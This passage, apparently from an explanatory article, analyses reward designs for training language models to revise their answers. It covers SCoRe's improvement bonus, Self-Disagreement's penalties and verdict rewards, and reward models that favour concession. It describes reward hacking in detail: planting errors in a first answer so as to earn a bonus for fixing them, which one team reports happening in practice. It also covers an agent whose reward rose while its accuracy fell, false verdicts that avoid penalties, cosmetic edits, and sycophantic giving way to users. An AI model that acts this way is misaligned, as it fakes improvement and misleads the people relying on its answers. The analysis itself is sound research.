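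The MATH model's break rate, the share of right first answers it made wrong, fell from 30 to 2 per cent, while its fix rate, the share of wrong first answers it corrected, rose from 10 to 14.5 per cent. If SCoRe had only made the model more reluctant to change its answers, the fix rate would have fallen too. Still, six extra fixes are weak evidence that the model got better at finding errors, particularly as training also changed which errors were left to fix. The HumanEval result is stronger, because the fix rate nearly doubled, from 17 to 32 per cent, while the break rate fell. Neither test included a neutral repeat, so the model may have made some of these fixes by solving the problem afresh. In the examples Kumar and colleagues examined, the model sometimes rewrote the whole solution and sometimes kept the correct parts and revised the rest, and it was especially good at repairing calculations.

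The large improvement on MATH is also partly due to a poor starting point. With Self-Refine, a prompting method in which the model criticizes its own answer before rewriting it, the untrained model broke right answers on only 4.2 per cent of problems and fixed wrong ones on 3.2 per cent. Changing the prompt alone therefore achieved 11.6 points of the 14.4-point reduction in breaks. Compared with Self-Refine, SCoRe's improvement is 5.4 points, about half from more fixes and half from fewer breaks. But on HumanEval, Self-Refine increased breaks to 11.0 per cent, so it is not a dependable substitute for training.

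A separate repair test shows why a study needs to include right first answers. Models had to correct faulty programs that another model had written. SCoRe scored 60.6 per cent and Pair-SFT, the imitation method trained on paired wrong and right solutions, scored 59.8. But when the two revised their own HumanEval programs, some of which were already right, SCoRe gained 12.2 points and Pair-SFT lost 1.8.

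Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the resulting models on MATH.

| Version | First answer right | Revised answer right | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 |
| Imitation (STaR) instead of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | 2.2 |
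| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Removing either the bonus or the first stage roughly halved the gain from revision, but revision still helped in both cases. The bonus added 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500, and the paper gives no margin of error. It also doesn't report how many fixes and breaks each reduced version made, so the bonus may have helped by producing fixes, preventing breaks, or both.

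In the last row, a model trained to answer once was right 61.8 per cent of the time, so SCoRe's two attempts added 2.6 points but produced about twice as much text. Kumar and colleagues also compared revising solutions with sampling more of them, using a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions that had each been revised once raised it by 10.5. Over ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second and then levelled off.

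### What the bonus pays for

An improvement bonus seems to pay a model for changing its answer. The algebra shows that, in the form SCoRe uses, it does not. Rearranged, the reward for the second attempt is

(1 + α)r2 − αr1.

r1 is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt, so subtracting αr1 works like a baseline and doesn't change the average update. On average, the bonus only multiplies the weight on r2 by 1 + α, which is 11 in SCoRe.

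Ending with a right answer earns 11 more than ending with a wrong one, whether the first answer was right or wrong. After a wrong first answer, correcting it earns 11 and staying wrong earns 0. After a right one, keeping it earns 1 and changing it to a wrong one earns −10. So the earlier threshold for blind changing stays at s / (1 + s), where s is the chance that changing a wrong answer makes it right. If keeping every answer earns more than blind changing when only the final answer is rewarded, it also earns more with the bonus.

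One reason the bonus might help is that it makes the reward for a good revision 11 times as large relative to the drift penalty and the reward for the first attempt. The shared parameters therefore move mainly in directions that improve the second attempt. A developer could achieve that without a bonus by multiplying r2 by 11.

The other possible reason is less noise. The model in the earlier example gets half its first answers right, keeps 90 per cent of those and fixes 20 per cent of the others. The table compares its second attempt's advantages under three schemes, before any division by the standard deviation. The middle column is divided by 11 to put it on the same scale as the others.

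| Outcome | Final-correctness reward, average over all revisions | With the bonus (α = 10), average over all revisions | Final-correctness reward, average for the same first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | +0.45 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Break | −0.55 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Fix | +0.45 | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| Still wrong | −0.55 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The bonus gives almost the same advantages as comparing several revisions of one first answer, but needs only one revision per first answer. In a finite batch, giving copied answers so little credit could slow the drift towards copying, even though the average update has the same direction. Kumar and colleagues similarly describe the bonus as emphasizing only the changes that alter correctness. They did not test multiplying r2 by 11 without subtracting anything, which would have separated the effects of weight and noise.

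### When the bonus reaches the first answer

This analysis assumes that the bonus affects only the second attempt. Reinforcement learning often credits an action with later rewards too, scaled by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues set that factor to 0, so the first attempt receives credit only for its own correctness. With a factor of 1, as with trajectory-level credit, the first attempt receives credit for the total,

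r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α)r1 + (1 + α)r2.

If α is greater than 1, the coefficient of r1 is negative, so for a given final answer the total reward is higher when the first answer is wrong. The next table shows the totals for α = 2.

| Outcome | No bonus | Bonus for improvement | Bonus for improvement, plus 2 × r1 at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fix | 1 | 3 | 3 |
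| Break | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Still wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a model that could have answered correctly at once earns more by first writing a wrong answer and then correcting it. With α = 10, it would earn 11 for doing this and 2 for answering correctly at once.

Honest errors could earn more as well. If b is the break rate and f the fix rate, a right first answer leads to an average total of 2 − (1 + α)b and a wrong one to (1 + α)f. Being right first is worth more only if

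b + f < 2 / (1 + α).

For α = 10 the limit is about 0.18. SCoRe's trained model had a combined rate of about 0.17 on MATH, just below the limit, and about 0.38 on HumanEval, well above it. At the HumanEval rates, if the bonus had also applied to the first attempt, the update would on average have favoured wrong first answers, even without planted errors.

Kumar and colleagues did try a discount factor of 0.8, together with α = 1, and the model collapsed into not changing just as it had under ordinary training. The algebra makes that unsurprising. The first attempt's credit was then

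r1 + 0.8 × [r2 + (r2 − r1)] = 0.2r1 + 1.6r2,

which gives 1.8 for a right answer kept and 1.6 for a fix. Answering correctly and repeating the answer was still the best strategy. With the same discount factor and α = 10, the credit would have been 1.8 for a right answer kept and 8.8 for a fix, a strong incentive to fail first, but the paper reports no such run.

The remedy is to add αr1 to the reward for the first attempt, as in the last column of the table. The reward for the second attempt subtracts the same amount, so the total becomes r1 + (1 + α)r2. Keeping a right answer now earns one point more than fixing a wrong one, whatever the value of α.

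A bonus for improving on the first answer is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They assign each situation a number called its potential and give a bonus at each step equal to the new potential, multiplied by the discount factor, minus the old one. They proved that such bonuses never change which policy is best. Without discounting, the potentials in between cancel, so the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one.

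For two attempts, the potential can be 0 before the first answer, αr1 after it and αr2 after the second. The bonuses then add up to αr2. The theorem requires the potential to be the same at every ending, but here it depends on the final answer, so the bonuses raise that answer's weight from 1 to 1 + α. SCoRe's bonus subtracts αr1 at the second attempt without adding it at the first, which is harmless as long as the first attempt receives no credit for later rewards.

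Ng, Harada and Russell also describe a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. It earned a bonus for getting closer but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles. A bonus that rewarded corrections without penalizing new errors would have the same fault over several rounds of revision, since a model could spoil a correct answer and then fix it to earn the bonus again. SCoRe's bonus subtracts α when the model spoils the answer and adds α when it fixes it, so the model gains nothing from the cycle.

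Once the missing reward is restored, however, the total no longer favours improvement over being right from the start. It rewards right answers, with the most weight on the last one. An improvement bonus therefore cannot specifically reward the skill of finding errors. Depending on which answers receive credit for it, the bonus either makes a right revision count for more or rewards a wrong first answer.

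### A separate value for each outcome

A developer who wants to alter a model's readiness to change has to make the stakes unequal. Suppose that a fix earns F more than staying wrong, and that keeping a right answer earns B more than breaking it. If p is again the share of first answers that are right, always changing beats always keeping when

(1 − p) × s × F > p × B.

Only the ratio of F to B matters. It is 1 for a final-correctness reward, and it stays at 1 with SCoRe's bonus, which makes both F and B 11. CIPO gives −1 for a break, so its ratio is 1 to 2, and the penalty therefore lowers the threshold.

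In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) set a separate reward value for each outcome. Their model writes an answer, a critique that ends in a verdict of true or false, and a revised answer if the verdict is false. The first stage of reinforcement learning trains the answer and the verdict. The second adds the revision, with the rewards shown in the table below. The table omits a reward for correct formatting.

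| Outcome | Value for the revision | Total with one point for a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no revision | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, no revision | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer fixed | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer revised, still wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right answer revised, still right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right answer broken | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A revision that stays wrong gets a penalty of 0.3, so the model can't earn reward just by changing its answer.

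These settings differ from the paper's description of the method, in which a successful correction is rewarded and a break is penalized more than an unnecessary revision. In the published settings, a correction carries a small penalty and the other two values are equal. The sign of the correction value matters despite its small size because this stage applies the same advantage to the whole output, including the first answer. If the value were +0.1, a fix would receive 1.1 in total and a right answer left alone would receive 1, so the model could increase its reward by planting an error in its first answer and then fixing it. At −0.1, a fix receives 0.9, which removes that incentive.

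The rewards in the table make the model more cautious about revising. With s = 0.5, blind changing increases the average reward only when fewer than one sixth of first answers are right, compared with one third under a final-correctness reward. This caution extends to answers the model has good reason to think wrong. If it has a chance f of fixing such an answer, the average reward for revising is 1.2f − 0.3, which is positive only when f exceeds one quarter. On harder problems, where f is below that threshold, the model gets more reward on average for leaving a known error in place.

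Keeping the 0.3 penalty also gives the model a reason to call a wrong answer correct. The format rules require a revision after every verdict of false, so a model that expects its revision to fail can avoid the penalty only by breaking the format or declaring the wrong answer correct. The second stage no longer rewards accurate verdicts, so nothing in the reward directly discourages this. The paper reports verdict accuracy only up to the end of the first stage, so it is unclear whether accuracy later declined.

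In the second stage, final accuracy averaged over eight benchmarks rose from 43.9 to 48.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 34.7 to 39.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 33.5 to 34.3 for Llama3.1-8B. Ordinary GRPO reached 46.6, 39.0 and 31.6 per cent respectively. For the 3-billion-parameter model, outputs on MATH500 were nearly half as long as those of common alternatives, which Han and colleagues attribute to the model stopping once it has confirmed its answer. These results show that the whole procedure works fairly well, but they don't show how much the table of values contributes, because the second stage also brought further training and a reward for the final answer. The main results also don't separate wrong answers that were corrected from right answers that were made wrong.

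### Earning the reward without correcting anything

Planted errors have occurred in practice. Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer and then answer again, with one score for the whole exchange. They report that first answers degraded in their own code because correcting a flawed answer increased the reward. They don't say which version of the reward caused this or how far accuracy fell, so their account shows that the exploit can happen but not how readily.

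The final reward removes most of the incentive to plant an error and then fix it. Leaving aside the part that depends on the model's verdict, keeping a right answer earns 2 points. Fixing a wrong answer earns 2 if the model's counter-argument also proposed a wrong answer, and 1 if it proposed the right one, so planting an error never earns more than starting with a right answer and keeping it.

To check for planted errors, Abbasloo and Cheng compared first-answer accuracy across training methods at the same number of steps. Accuracy under their method averaged 55.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 36.9 per cent for Gemma-2 9B, against 54.1 and 37.0 per cent for models trained on accuracy alone. This is a better test than comparing the model with its untrained version, because ordinary learning could raise accuracy enough to hide some planted errors. They also checked whether the model was just adopting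 the counter-argument's answer. The final answer matched the counter-argument's in 69 per cent of cases when training didn't reward the exchange, and in 39 to 42 per cent when it rewarded the verdict. They point out that a model that rejected good challenges would still pass all these checks.

SCoRe's published results show no clear sign of planted errors in first answers. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by two problems on HumanEval, a drop too small to be meaningful.

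A model could also make cosmetic edits, which matter most when a fallible judge scores the revision. In *ManimCode*, Liang and Liao (2026) train a small model to revise programs that draw educational animations. When the original program already runs, a larger model compares the old and new videos twice, once in each order. The revision earns 1 if it wins both comparisons, −1 if it loses both or fails to run, and 0 otherwise. Near-duplicates of the original always earn 0, "to discourage trivial changes". This rule seems to be a precaution, since they do not report that the model had been making such edits.

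One weakness of the rule is that a score of 0 is not neutral when training compares revisions with one another. If seven of eight revisions earn −1 and the eighth, a near-copy, earns 0, the near-copy has an advantage of +1, and the update makes the model more likely to leave the program alone. That is sensible if every real revision made the video worse, but on difficult programs it could also teach the model to stop trying.

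The other weakness is that a good correction can be very small. In one of Kumar and colleagues' HumanEval examples, the model repaired a program that counts even and odd digits by taking the absolute value of the input, and changed nothing else. A rule against trivial edits could withhold the reward from such a repair, depending on how similar two programs must be to count as near-duplicates. With the rule in place, reinforcement learning still raised the share of requests that produced a working video from 88.6 to 96.6 per cent on one test and from 92.0 to 97.0 per cent on another, though the quality scores hardly moved.

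Developers may also want to reward the steps that usually accompany correction, such as checking a calculation or naming a fault. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes using rewards of this type to train a search agent, a model that looks up information before answering. The reward combined scores for the answer's correctness and its support in the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The other parts counted whether or not the answer was correct. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Training later broke down, and did so again after Verma doubled the permitted output length.

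Verma's remedy was to multiply all the behavioural terms by a gate that depends on correctness. If F1 is the overlap between the agent's answer and the right one, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate is

F1 / (1 + e^−F1).

The gate is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a complete match, so a wrong answer gets no bonus for looking well researched. Verma reports that the agent trained worse without the gate, and warns that on very hard tasks the gate stays at 0 and the agent learns nothing from the behavioural terms. The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong, so the agent can then repeat useless searches without penalty.

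This is one developer's account of one agent, and the agent was not revising its answers. But a reward for self-criticism could fail in the same way, since a model can learn to write convincing critiques without fixing anything. Giving the reward only when the final answer is right would exclude critiques that leave an answer wrong. It would still reward a model that criticized a right answer for a nonexistent fault and then repeated the answer. To prevent that, the reward would have to depend on whether the critique was right about the first answer.

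## Rewarding the judgement that comes before the change

A program can score a one-word verdict more easily than a critique written in ordinary prose, so a developer can require the model to give a verdict on its first answer before it answers again, as Han and colleagues do. The checker uses the stored solution to test whether the verdict is right, and the reward counts the verdict and the revised answer separately. In the exchange about remainders, a model that calls its answer of 1 wrong and then answers 5 earns credit for the verdict but not for the revised answer. A model that answers 3, wrongly reports a fault in its working and then answers 3 again loses the credit for the verdict.

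The verdict reward gives the model credit for reporting doubts that do not affect its reward for the final answer. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, and w is again the model's estimate of the probability that its first answer is wrong. Calling the answer wrong earns w on average and calling it right earns 1 − w, so the model should report an error whenever w is above one half. In the earlier example, w was 0.6, and the reward for the final answer favoured keeping the answer. A model given both rewards does best to call that answer wrong and still keep it, because it probably could not find a better one.

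The verdict reward still depends on p, the share of first answers that are right. A model that calls every answer right earns p on average, and one that calls every answer wrong earns 1 − p. The check used earlier reports 70 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of right answers. A model that follows it earns 0.7 + 0.1p, which beats both fixed verdicts only when p is between about 0.27 and 0.78. If 90 per cent of first answers are right, the model earns more by calling every answer right than by using the check.

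### Verdicts on solutions and on search results

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to alternate between writing a solution and judging whether it is correct. If the model judges the solution incorrect, it writes another; otherwise, it ends the reply. It may therefore lose a right answer by wrongly rejecting it, and a wrong answer becomes final if the model fails to notice the error.

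The models first learned this pattern by imitating a few thousand examples. Ma and colleagues then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. One gave the whole reply +1 if its last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong. The other scored every step:

- a solution earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong
- a verdict earned +1 if it was right about the preceding solution and −1 if it was wrong.

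Each step's baseline was the average reward of steps with the same history of earlier rewards. For example, a second solution written after a wrong solution and an accurate verdict was compared only with others written in that position. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | After imitation | Every step scored | Last solution scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
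| Qwen2-7B | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Scoring the verdicts brought no clear gain in accuracy over scoring only the last solution, but the step-by-step version also scored intermediate solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring verdicts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both kinds of training raised the fix rate and lowered the break rate. Scoring every step raised the share of right verdicts more, while scoring only the last solution more consistently raised the share of wrong answers that the model caught. Ma and colleagues suggest that step-by-step scoring improves verdicts indiscriminately. That would fit the calculation above, because when most solutions are right, a model can earn most of the verdict reward by confirming them.

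Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of checking an answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again and compared answers, it correctly judged 91.2 per cent of right first answers but only 56.7 per cent of wrong ones. When it checked the answer without solving the problem again, the figures were 82.8 and 68.0 per cent. They chose the second method for training because its verdicts were more balanced. By the signal-detection formulas given earlier, though, the second method caught more errors mainly because it had a lower threshold for reporting them (0.24 against 0.59). Its sensitivity was slightly lower (1.4 against 1.5).

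*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) rewards verdicts on evidence instead of answers. After each search, its search agent must state whether the results are useful. If it calls them useless, it has to search again, and its next step ignores them. During training, a second model scores how relevant the results are to the right answer, and a cut-off of 0.7 turns this score into the correct verdict, useful or useless. The agent receives a fixed reward if its own verdict matches and a fixed penalty if it does not.

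The agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones 37.7 per cent of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model and 31.2 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter one, averaged over eight question-answering benchmarks. The best competing methods reached 34.6 and 28.8 per cent. Removing the relevance model lowered the smaller agent's score to 25.9 per cent, while replacing it with a simple search for the answer's text gave 30.1 per cent, so even a crude check on the verdict seems to have helped.

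An analysis of individual cases classifies 40 to 50 per cent of the agent's verdicts as beneficial and usually fewer than 25 per cent as harmful. It is less informative because it treats the rejection of useful results as neutral, even when the agent wrongly dismisses good evidence.

### Arguing against its own answer

Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, has the model judge an argument against its own answer. The model first answers the question. In a separate context, the same model reads the question and the answer and argues against the answer, even where it seems correct. Back in the original conversation, the model says whether the answer proposed by the counter-argument is right, then gives its revised answer.

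Suppose the model answers 3 to the remainder problem and its counter-argument claims that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. The model should judge the counter-argument "incorrect" and keep 3. If it first answers 1 and the counter-argument arrives at 3, it should judge the counter-argument "correct" and change its answer. The model writes the counter-argument without access to the stored solution, so it can't object only to wrong answers. Training leaves the words of the counter-argument out of the update, to avoid teaching the model to raise weak objections that it can easily dismiss.

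If r1, r2 and v are 1 when the first answer, the revised answer and the verdict are right and 0 when they are wrong, the reward is

r1 + β × r2 + 0.4 × v − 0.5 × (surrender) − 0.5 × (stubbornness).

Surrender is 1 if the first answer was right and the revised answer is wrong. Stubbornness is 1 if the first answer was wrong, the counter-argument proposed the right one, and the revised answer is still wrong. The multiplier β is normally 1, but it rises to 2 if both the first answer and the counter-argument are wrong, because the model must find a right answer that neither contains. If the first answer or the verdict is unreadable, the whole reward is −0.75. This method rewards the verdict separately, but GRPO gives the first answer, the verdict and the revised answer the same advantage, so the verdict doesn't get separate credit.

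The table leaves out the 0.4 points for a right verdict, which are available in every row.

| First answer | Counter-argument | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### Equal penalties

Abbasloo and Cheng call the symmetry between the two penalties "load-bearing". They argue that punishing only surrender would make the model's answers more stable but also harder to correct. Suppose that either the first answer or the counter-argument is right, and the model assigns probability q to the counter-argument. Under the table's values, yielding gains 1.5 × q and holding gains 1.5 × (1 − q), so the model should yield when q is above one half. Without the penalty for stubbornness, a justified change would gain only 1 point,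 so the model should yield only when q is above 0.6.

A plain final-correctness reward also sets this threshold at one half. Together, the two penalties therefore leave the model's best choice unchanged but increase the reward lost for each mistake by 50 per cent.

In two training runs, the researchers raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2, which lowered the threshold from one half to one third. Compared with the standard version, the model held 5.3 points less often when it should have held and yielded 6.5 points more often when it should have yielded. The average of the two rates did not change significantly, and the odds ratio fell slightly. Adjusting the penalty weights let the researchers trade surrender against stubbornness, but not reduce both.

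The paper's experiments give little evidence that high accuracy requires equal penalties. One alternative reward penalized surrender and the adoption of wrong counter-arguments, but not the refusal of right ones. It also added a bonus of 0.3 for corrections the model made itself and halved the reward for the first answer. Accuracy after the exchange was 71.9 per cent, against 72.2 for the standard reward, a difference of one question in 327. Each figure comes from a single training run, and total accuracy does not show how the model balanced holding its answer against yielding. Still, equal penalties look more like a reasonable choice than a condition for the method to work.

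### Results against the model's own arguments

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on problems from eight collections covering mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. They kept only questions that the untrained model solved in more than 5 and at most 60 per cent of its attempts, which left 476 of 2,629. During training, the counter-argument was for the right answer in 38 per cent of the exchanges that began with a wrong answer, and for a wrong answer in 57 per cent of those that began with a right one. The models therefore practised both keeping right answers and changing wrong ones, unlike models trained only on failures.

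In the main test, the researchers trained the same model in several ways, with the same data and answer checker each time, and compared the results on 327 other questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B against its own counter-arguments, with surrendered answers given as a share of all questions.

| Training | Right answers surrendered | Revised answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 62.8% |
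| Accuracy of a single answer | 13.9% | 61.7% |
| Revision with no opposing argument | 15.0% | 60.7% |
| SCoRe | 12.2% | 64.9% |
| Full exchange, only the first answer rewarded | 14.0% | 61.8% |
| Self-Disagreement, verdict required but unrewarded | 2.9% | 70.5% |
| Self-Disagreement, full reward | 1.0% | 73.5% |

About 68 per cent of the untrained model's first answers were correct, and it gave up roughly 15 per cent of those correct answers. Only the two versions that rewarded the answer given after a counter-argument lowered that share.

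Training for accuracy alone may even make a model more likely to give up right answers when challenged. Over 290 steps, the first-answer accuracy of the model trained this way rose from 67.6 to 71.4 per cent, while the share of right answers it gave up under challenge rose from 31.8 to 38.9 per cent. That share varied considerably between neighbouring checkpoints, but its upward trend across 30 checkpoints was statistically significant.

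The SCoRe result also limits what Kumar and colleagues' findings imply about how models respond when their answers are challenged. Abbasloo and Cheng applied the published SCoRe method to their own questions. On nine public benchmarks, it raised Qwen's first-answer accuracy from 53.3 to 55.3 per cent, almost as much as Self-Disagreement did. Yet the SCoRe-trained model gave up slightly more right answers in response to its own counter-arguments than the untrained model did. Learning to revise after a general warning of a possible error evidently did not teach it to resist a specific wrong argument.

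The comparison favours Self-Disagreement in one respect, because the test gives the model an argument and asks for a verdict, as its training did. SCoRe and the models trained to answer once had no practice with either. The researchers checked whether the request for a verdict put these models at a disadvantage, and found that on Qwen it helped them. Without it, they and the untrained model gave up right answers on a further 6.6 to 7.3 per cent of questions. But the results still compare training on this kind of exchange with training on something else, and do not show that SCoRe is worse at revising when it faces no opposing argument.

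### Better judgement or greater reluctance

To test whether the trained models had simply stopped changing their answers, Abbasloo and Cheng presented each model's stored first answers to 17 challengers. The challengers included small open models, frontier systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the untrained model and the model's own critique. For exchanges in which either the first answer or the challenge was right, the table shows how often each model ended on the right answer when it should have kept its first answer and when it should have accepted the challenge.

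| Model | Held when right | Yielded when wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% | 6.0 |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 9.1 |
| Gemma, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% | 4.6 |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 10.6 |

Both trained models became much more reluctant to change. Qwen failed to benefit from 16 per cent of right challenges before training and 47 per cent afterwards, despite the penalty for stubbornness. The odds ratios also rose, so the models became better at distinguishing right challenges from wrong ones.

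The training data help explain the reluctance. If half the first answers in training were right, the figures above imply that the model should have held its answer in about three exchanges for every two in which it should have yielded. Equal penalties do not correct for this imbalance, so the model does better to hold when the evidence is weak.

On the test questions the imbalance was larger. The trained Qwen should have held its answer in 41.2 per cent of exchanges and yielded in only 13.0 per cent, so a general reluctance to change would have raised its accuracy considerably. Both sides were right in a further 31.7 per cent, so a model that kept all of Qwen's first answers would have been right in 72.9 per cent of exchanges, compared with 75.8 per cent for the trained model and 63.5 per cent for the untrained one. On Gemma, keeping every first answer would have scored 58.4 per cent, compared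 with 67.4 per cent for the trained model and 52.1 per cent for the untrained one. Better judgement of when to yield must therefore account for at least part of both results, but only a modest part on Qwen.

How much a model gains from considering counter-arguments also depends on which model makes them. Against its own counter-arguments, the trained Qwen scored 0.4 points more than it would have by keeping every first answer, and the trained Gemma scored 0.8 points less. Against GPT-5.5, Qwen scored 8.4 points more than it would have by always keeping its first answer or always adopting GPT-5.5's, whichever scored higher. The trained models thus gained little from arguments like those in their training, which came from a model no stronger than themselves, and more from the arguments of stronger models.

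### Comparisons with the same exchange

Training changes a model's first answers and therefore the challenges to them, so Abbasloo and Cheng also gave every model the untrained model's first answers and the same stored challenges. The trained Qwen held in 89.4 per cent of the cases where it should have, compared with 53.4 per cent for the untrained model, but yielded in 58.3 per cent of the cases where it should have, compared with 84.0 per cent. The average of the two rates rose by 5.1 points on Qwen and 17.2 on Gemma, and the uncertainty intervals were well above zero. The odds ratio roughly doubled on Qwen and more than tripled on Gemma.

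In signal detection terms, Qwen's sensitivity rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 and Gemma's from 0.8 to 1.6. Their thresholds for changing an answer moved further, from −0.45 to 0.52 for Qwen and from −1.09 to 0.46 for Gemma. If changing a right answer and keeping a wrong one are equally bad, both models were too ready to change before training and too reluctant afterwards. Under the same conditions, SCoRe's odds ratios were 7.4 on Qwen and 6.4 on Gemma, compared with 6.0 and 4.5 for the untrained models and roughly 12 and 15 for Self-Disagreement.

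The researchers' most direct answer to the objection that training only made the model reluctant to switch is a comparison with an untrained model that switches equally often. They used questions from the nine public benchmarks, with stored challenges from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the untrained model wrote its revised answer, they raised the probability of its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained model. On Gemma, the trained model was still 7.5 points more accurate after the Gemini challenges and 4.4 points more accurate after the Claude ones. On Qwen, the leads were 12.4 and 8.3 points, but the adjustments fixed in advance were too weak to match the trained model's switching rate, so the researchers had to add stronger ones later.

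This is good evidence against the view that the trained model only changes its answers less often, but the control is an imperfect stand-in for a cautious model. The adjustment comes after the untrained model has written its reasoning, so it may force the model to reject a challenge that its reasoning supports. A model that had learned to be cautious might reason differently from the start. Telling the untrained model to keep its answer barely worked. Even when told to change only if the challenge was proved "beyond doubt", Qwen accepted 81 per cent of correct challenges, so the prompted models never switched as rarely as the trained model.

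Another measure requires no matching. The researchers sampled eight revised answers to each exchange and measured how often a right challenge drew more switches than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so that chance is 0.5. On the 327 questions, this score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 on Qwen and from 0.60 to 0.86 on Gemma. The untrained Gemma switched its answer so often that many exchanges probably tied at or near eight switches out of eight, which would pull its score towards 0.5 and exaggerate the improvement. Qwen was less one-sided, so its smaller gain is easier to trust.

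### What the reward for the verdict contributes

The version that required a verdict without rewarding it had already reduced Qwen's rate of surrender from 10.3 to 2.9 per cent of questions. With the same exchanges for both versions, adding the reward made Qwen hold 6.2 points more often when it should have held and yield 7.6 points less often when it should have yielded. The average of the two rates did not change significantly, though the odds ratio rose by about a fifth. Rewarding the verdict therefore seems to have raised the threshold for changing an answer much more than it improved discrimination. Most of the improvement in discrimination was already present when the model had to give a verdict but was rewarded only for its answers.

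Stating the verdict may matter more than the reward for it, but the evidence is mixed. In a run with both penalties but no verdict, Qwen's final answer was right in only 59.9 per cent of exchanges. A run with neither the penalties nor a verdict reached 68.2 per cent, so a verdict is not essential. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper does not explain why adding penalties without a verdict would lower accuracy so much.

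An untrained model's verdict may also have little influence on its answer. When Abbasloo and Cheng artificially raised the probability that the untrained model would reject the challenge, it changed its verdict but not its revised answer. A model trained with the full reward, by contrast, earns the most by giving a correct verdict and acting on it.

The content of the opposing argument mattered too. Averaged over the nine public benchmarks, Self-Disagreement raised Qwen's accuracy after its own counter-arguments by 5.9 points. A version that judged its own answer with no opposing argument gained 2.4 points. Another version replaced the counter-argument with a fixed passage about insufficient rigour that proposed no answer. The right verdict on this passage was always "incorrect", so the model could never earn a reward for yielding to it, but it still gained 2.7 points. The model therefore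 got nearly half the benefit without any practice in recognizing a correct challenge. Drawing the counter-arguments from the larger Qwen3-14B gave a gain of 5.1 points, no better than using the model's own.

Under the verdict reward, a model also earns the same credit for accepting a counter-argument with the right answer whether or not its reasoning is sound, so a rewarded update may not be warranted. Three frontier models judged a sample of the exchanges without access to the stored solutions. In 49 per cent of 89 cases where an untrained model had corrected itself, they found that it had merely conceded or repeated the challenge. They did not grade the trained models' corrections, so it remains unclear whether those had better grounds.

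The same method reduced surrender in four other models, including Gemma 3 12B, where it fell from 20.2 to 2.6 per cent of questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 6.6 to 2.6 per cent. It helped much less when both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. The trained Qwen found the right answer in only 4.3 per cent of these cases, although the reward for doing so was double. Gemma found it in 3.8 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent before training.

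All these results come from one recent preprint, and the largest model trained in it has 14 billion parameters. Every reward, whether for the answers or the verdict, relies on an exact match with a stored answer. A developer could apply the method to a disputed calculation, but not directly to a disagreement over advice or the quality of an essay.

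## How human preferences and reward models can pay for giving way

When there is no stored solution, the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices. If those people tended to prefer replies that agreed with the user, the reward model can score a reply that gives way above one that correctly defends the original answer.

### From a preference to a habit

Suppose the model correctly answers 3 to the earlier remainder problem, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model might defend its answer by repeating the division, 192 = 27 × 7 + 3, or it might thank the user, apologise for the mistake and change its answer to 1. An answer checker would give one point for defending the answer and none for changing it.

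Now suppose that annotators compare the two replies. A quarter of them do the division and choose the defence. The rest don't check, and 80 per cent of those choose the concession, because it is courteous and seems to correct a mistake. The concession wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices exactly must score the concession higher by

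ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

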